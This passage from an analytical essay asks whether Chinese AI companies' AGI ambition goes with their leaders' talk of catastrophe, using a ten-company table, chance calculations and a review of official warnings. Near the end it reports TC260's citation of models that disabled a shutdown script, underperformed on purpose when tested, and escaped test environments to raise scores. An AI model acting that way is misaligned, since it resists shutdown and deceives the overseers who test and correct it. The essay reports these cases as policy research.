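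The reply is right that the Seoul pledge helps critics, but it doesn't show that the pledge changed what Zhipu or MiniMax did. Zhipu has also drawn more criticism for its missing framework than Moonshot, StepFun or Baichuan, none of which signed, and unfortunately a cautious company might learn from this to sign nothing.

The Chinese commitments are weaker as a standard because they set no deadline and require no particular document, but they may eventually have more effect. The alliance behind them works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that an earlier industry pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan will have to comply whether or not they signed. They still won't have to hold back a dangerous model unless regulators add a clause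 requiring it.

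## Did AGI ambition go with more talk of catastrophe?

Ambition to build AGI could make a company's leaders more or less likely to talk about catastrophe. On the conviction hypothesis, people who expect to build AGI also take its dangers seriously and find catastrophe easier to discuss, so the startups would mention it more than the incumbents. On the business hypothesis, they find it harder to discuss because they have a product to sell and investors to reassure, so the startups would mention it less. Both effects could also be at work in the same founder and cancel out.

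Press reports on StepFun's leaders contain nothing about loss of control, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 WAIC lists Zhu Yibo, a co-founder and now the chief technology officer, among the signatories of the Shanghai Consensus. Scientists agreed on that text at the fourth IDAIS meeting, between 22 and 25 July 2025. They warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control, and that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' safety measures. No known remark by StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, addresses the subject.

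### Ten companies side by side

In the table, "strong" ambition means leaders made AGI or superintelligence a main aim of the company. "Moderate" means it was one project among several, and "weak" means they put applications first or thought AGI was far off.

| Company | AGI ambition | Strongest remark on risk | Kind | Prompted? | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Strong | Zhang Peng signs the Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Catastrophe remark | Unprompted | Both |
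| Moonshot AI | Strong | Yang Zhilin says one cannot rule out that AI destroys civilisation, posted November 2026 | Catastrophe remark | Prompted | Chinese |
| MiniMax | Strong | Yan Junjie calls the error rate the most critical issue, July 2024 | General safety language | Unprompted | Chinese |
| StepFun | Strong | Zhu Yibo signs the Shanghai Consensus, July 2025 | Catastrophe remark | Unprompted | Both |
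| Baichuan | Strong, then moderate from 2025 | Wang Xiaochuan compares AI to a child its parents need not fear, February 2026 | Just short of a catastrophe remark | Unclear | Chinese |
| Baidu | Weak | Robin Li calls stagnation the biggest threat, May 2023 | General safety language | Unprompted | Chinese |
| Alibaba | Moderate, then strong from 2025 | Jack Ma says AI is no threat, August 2019 | Catastrophe remark (denial) | Prompted | Both |
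| Tencent | Weak | Pony Ma wants AI to be controllable, September 2018 | General safety language | Unprompted | Chinese |
| ByteDance | Moderate | Li Hang signs the Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Catastrophe remark | Unprompted | Both |
| Huawei | Weak | Ren Zhengfei says AI is less harmful than the atomic bomb, January 2020 | Catastrophe remark (denial) | Prompted | Foreign |

People at three startups and three incumbents remarked on catastrophe. The tie is not very meaningful, because it combines warnings made after ChatGPT's release with two denials made before it. Li Hang and Zhu also did not run their companies, and Yang's answer may be much older than the post it appeared in.

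### What ten cases can show

Even a clear pattern among ten companies would be weak evidence. If four of the five startups had made a catastrophe remark and only one of the five incumbents had, the gap could still be due to chance. There are 252 ways to choose five companies out of ten. In 25 of them, four are startups and one is an incumbent (5 × 5), and in one more, all five are startups. If chance alone decided which five companies made a remark, startups would therefore lead by at least that much in 26 of 252 cases, or about 10 per cent.

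The real counts depend on whose remarks qualify, and from when, but the gap is small on any reasonable rule.

| Remarks included | Startups | Incumbents | Probability that chance would give the startups at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any senior figure, any date | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 74% |
| Any senior figure, 2023–2025 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 50% |
| Chief executives only, 2023–2025 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% |

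In the middle row, for example, three of the ten companies have a remark. If those three were picked at random, at least two would be startups half the time (60 of 120 possible combinations). Alibaba arguably belongs with the startups, since it adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025. Moving it makes the middle row two of six against one of four, which is no stronger evidence of a difference.

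The counts support neither hypothesis, but they don't rule out an effect of ambition either. Researchers often look for a result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. With five companies on each side, only 5–0, 5–1 and 4–0 in the startups' favour would meet that standard. Even if ambition tripled the chance of a catastrophe remark, from 20 to 60 per cent, one of those results would occur only about one time in seven.

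The cases are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed the same text at the same meeting, so a different guest list might have removed both of their companies from the count. And the entries for Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei cover only the best-known remarks, so a blank for one of them is less informative than a blank for Moonshot.

### Invitations and questions

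Of the six catastrophe remarks, three are signatures on statements that scientists had organised, and three are replies to someone who had raised the danger. No leader of these ten companies is known to have brought up catastrophe unprompted and in their own words.

Academic ties explain the signatures better than ambition does. IDAIS is mainly a gathering of scientists, so a company is more likely to sign if the scientists know somebody who works there. Zhipu's founder is a professor at Tsinghua, where two IDAIS participants, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, also work. ByteDance's signatory ran its research, not its business. Xue and Yao also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the association in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own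 AI Safety Institute*. Concordia AI reported that an official of China's planning agency confirmed at WAIC in 2025 that the association's founders had government support. It was therefore respectable for a company head to sign alongside these scientists.

If taking AGI seriously makes people warn about it, those who expect it sooner should give stronger warnings. The case of the scientist Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also fits poorly with this conviction hypothesis. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three prominent researchers, reports that he has consistently expected AGI at around 2045. He nonetheless signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Wang Xiaochuan expects AGI by 2030, and Yang expected "some degree" of it by early 2027, but neither has supported anything so drastic.

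But Tang Jie, Yang and Alibaba's Lin Junyang all have strong research records, and none of them went as far as warning of catastrophe in what ChinaTalk translated from AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua co-hosted. Academic ties seem to get company leaders invited to sign warnings, but not to make them much more likely to give their own.

The record offers little support for the idea that leaders warn about catastrophe mainly to impress foreigners. The two remarks made in conversation with famous foreigners, by Jack Ma to Elon Musk and by Ren Zhengfei beside Yuval Noah Harari, were both denials. Yang admitted the risk to a Chinese host, and Tang was plainer about the safety of superintelligence in his Chinese slides than in his English ones. The same holds for scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches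 given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. The signatures are harder to judge because the statements addressed both Chinese and foreign audiences.

Whether anyone asked the founders about danger probably matters more, and it may have distorted the comparison. Jack Ma and Ren were world-famous businessmen when they shared a stage with people who were alarmed about AI. The startup founders have mostly faced technology reporters and investors, who were interested in other things. If Yan Junjie had debated Musk, or Jiang had sat next to Harari, MiniMax and StepFun might each have a remark on danger from their chief executive. The incumbents' total could therefore be higher only because their founders were better known, which would hide a real effect of ambition. However, Tencent News asked Yang several questions about danger in an interview, and he never quite answered them.

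### What investors like to hear

Wang Xiaochuan recalled that investors in 2023 preferred AGI to medicine, and Yang thought investors' mindset determined whether to tell them a story about AGI or about an app. If founders talked about AGI partly to raise money, the "strong" entries in the table reflect fundraising as well as belief. The conviction hypothesis could then fail because the founders had less conviction than they seemed to. This can't be the whole explanation, since Tang dated his plan for a self-teaching model to 2019, long before ChatGPT made such plans fashionable.

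A taste for AGI stories also doesn't explain why founders leave out the danger, because a technology that might end civilisation sounds very powerful too. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), republished by Tsinghua's security centre, argues that countries and companies define AI risk in ways that suit them. Dong says American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents the country's technology giants as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong adds that companies do the same when they promote whichever safety tests favour their own methods.

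A Chinese startup in 2024 could not easily have used the American pitch that its own model might threaten humanity. Moonshot admitted that it had not matched GPT-4, and such a warning would have sounded odd when a better model was already on sale. If this explanation is right, a startup's talk of catastrophe depends more on how close it is to the leading models than on its ambition, and warnings should become more common as Chinese models improve.

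There are some signs that AGI ambition went with more talk of catastrophe. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran headlines on a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and steps to curb cyberattacks that use Moonshot's Kimi. Tang had made safety one of Zhipu's four priorities that July. Better models can explain the timing, but a rise in ambition can't, because Zhipu and Moonshot had wanted AGI all along. These steps are also mostly measures against misuse, which a company can take without talking about catastrophe.

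### What is safe to say

The first explanation foreigners tend to think of is political caution. In spring 2026 a group of AI writers and researchers, most of them Westerners, spent nine days visiting nearly every major Chinese laboratory. One of them, Afra Wang, described the trip in *Mandate of AI*. When the visitors asked about AGI, researchers kept giving the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." Afra took this as a sign that the researchers knew what not to say. Because the visitors might write anything down, she thought, the safest future to describe was one in which the speaker was redundant and the state's plans had worked.

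Afra attributed the modesty to an unspoken social contract in which companies build the technology, while the state and the academics it funds deal with jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life. This would explain why professors warn about extinction and chief executives don't. The essay also claims that Chinese thinking about AGI favours machines in the physical world over AI that builds better AI. That claim fits less well with statements by the founders of Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan and the chief executive of Alibaba, who have all described self-improving AI with enthusiasm.

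Nathan Lambert, an American researcher on the same trip, had a different impression. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reported that questions about long-term social risk or how models ought to behave often met with confusion, as if they were not part of the job. Lambert first attributed this to humility, but a correction added soon afterwards gave more weight to upbringing in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

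Afra described people who were guarded and Lambert described people who were uninterested, and a short visit can't easily tell the two apart. A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories gave some support to both accounts, commenting that Lambert had missed the rivalry between companies because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor, and that an engineering mindset often crowds out moral and political thinking about superintelligence. The leaked minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting, in which danger never came up, suggest a lack of interest. But most of the people the visitors met were researchers, who are less free than a founder to speak for their company.

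Something striking that a Chinese researcher tells a foreign blogger may also soon reach readers in China. Sinocism translated a state-linked Chinese commentary about the long posts that AI people write after visiting the country, many of which begin "I just returned from China".

Chinese executives have reason to be careful about what they say in public. In October 2020 Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he founded, which had expected to raise about $34 billion. Ma then largely disappeared from public view for about three months.

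However, Ma had attacked regulators, and a founder can warn about AI without attacking anyone. Zhang Peng signed a statement about existential risk that scientists then presented to senior officials, and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong 22 months later. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts generally avoid views that conflict with party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not decided what to think of it.

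Calling for a slowdown is riskier. When American AI leaders proposed one in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", according to Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* But Xi Jinping insisted during his visit to Washington that month that AI must stay under human control. A Chinese founder could reasonably conclude that asking for controllable AI is fine but suggesting that it be built more slowly is unwise. This may be why the founders so often use general safety language, but it doesn't explain why most of them avoid the phrase "loss of control", which officials use freely.

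### Official warnings, 2023 to 2026

Chinese officials talked publicly about uncontrolled AI before any of the five startup founders did. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI therefore has reason to collect the most encouraging examples, but the quotation still shows what an official was willing to say.

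In October 2023 the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative encouraged the use of AI to prevent AI risks, supported discussions about an international governing body under the United Nations, and called for AI to always remain under human control. Its safety language was general and did not explain how people might lose control.

TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, gave more detail in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the framework's treatment of risks from the most advanced AI as substantial. The committee listed the possibility that AI might one day gain resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, which would count as a catastrophe remark if a founder had said it.

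The warnings continued in 2025. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Premier Li Qiang argued at WAIC in July that people should always control AI, Concordia AI reported. The engineer Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, also spoke there and warned that AI in charge of its own training might develop beyond what people can predict or control.

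TC260 published the second version of its framework that September. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it covered weapons, open models and loss of control in more depth than the first. The committee wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures are sensible if the system has not learned to get round them. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer noted that its first version had soon led to technical standards.

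Official concern was limited. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control, but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to materialize soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Sheehan and Singer judged that the party gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

On 17 July 2026 Xi became the first Chinese president to speak at WAIC. In the transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she doubted that China's leaders shared Western safety researchers' worry, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.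 Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, thought the leadership had treated the risk as distant while Chinese models lagged and took it more seriously now that the models were catching up. Much the same explanation fits the companies' behaviour in 2026.

Two months later TC260 was far more specific. It released the third version of the framework on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee said that AI was beginning to accelerate its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and asked whether the speed and direction of that progress would exceed what people can foresee and control. It also cited industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real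 systems to raise their scores.

This partly answers Arcesati's doubt, at least for the officials and experts who write standards. A model that hides its abilities from testers is what Western researchers call an alignment problem. TC260 also wanted research towards agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks, although it still called innovation the first priority.

The founders do not seem to have been responding to any of this. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines five months after the October 2023 initiative but six months before the committee's first framework. Tang signed in Venice in the same month as that framework, and Zhu signed in Shanghai just before Li Qiang's speech. The dates of scientists' meetings determined when all three signed. Tang announced "extreme safety governance" six days before Xi's speech. Only Tang's November 2026 remark about human oversight looks as if it might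 have followed the official wording.

By the end of 2025, officials had been using the language of human control for more than two years, which showed that the subject was acceptable. Yan, Jiang and Wang had still not used that language to describe a catastrophe, and Yang had not clearly done so. This suggests that political fear was not the main thing holding founders back, because they should otherwise have become much more outspoken.

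### Two companies that changed course

Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, since its leader, nationality and academic connections stay much the same. Baichuan and Alibaba are especially useful because they changed in different ways. Baichuan gave up building general-purpose models in 2025, which reduced Wang's commercial interest in AGI, but he went on predicting it and his belief apparently didn't weaken. Alibaba's stated belief grew when it adopted superintelligence as a goal, but its business of renting out computing power stayed roughly the same.

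The business hypothesis predicts Wang should have spoken more freely once he no longer needed money for a general model. He did, but he offered hopeful speculation rather than warnings, and he still had a medical product to sell.

The conviction hypothesis predicts that Alibaba's Eddie Wu would say more about danger after he committed the company to superintelligence, but he barely did. His case is weaker evidence about the business hypothesis, which predicts that he would talk less about catastrophe. He is not known to have mentioned it in 2024, so there was little room for a decrease in 2025.

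Tang became more specific about safety between 2024 and 2026 although Zhipu's aim had not changed, so some of Wang's new boldness would probably have come with time anyway. But Wu's silence became more striking over time, because better models gave him more reason each year to discuss control.

Wu also had colleagues who knew the subject. Sheehan and Singer found that TC260 thanked Alibaba, among other organisations, in the second version of its framework, which put human control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI. That version came out in September 2025, the same month Wu told the Apsara conference that AI would learn to improve itself.
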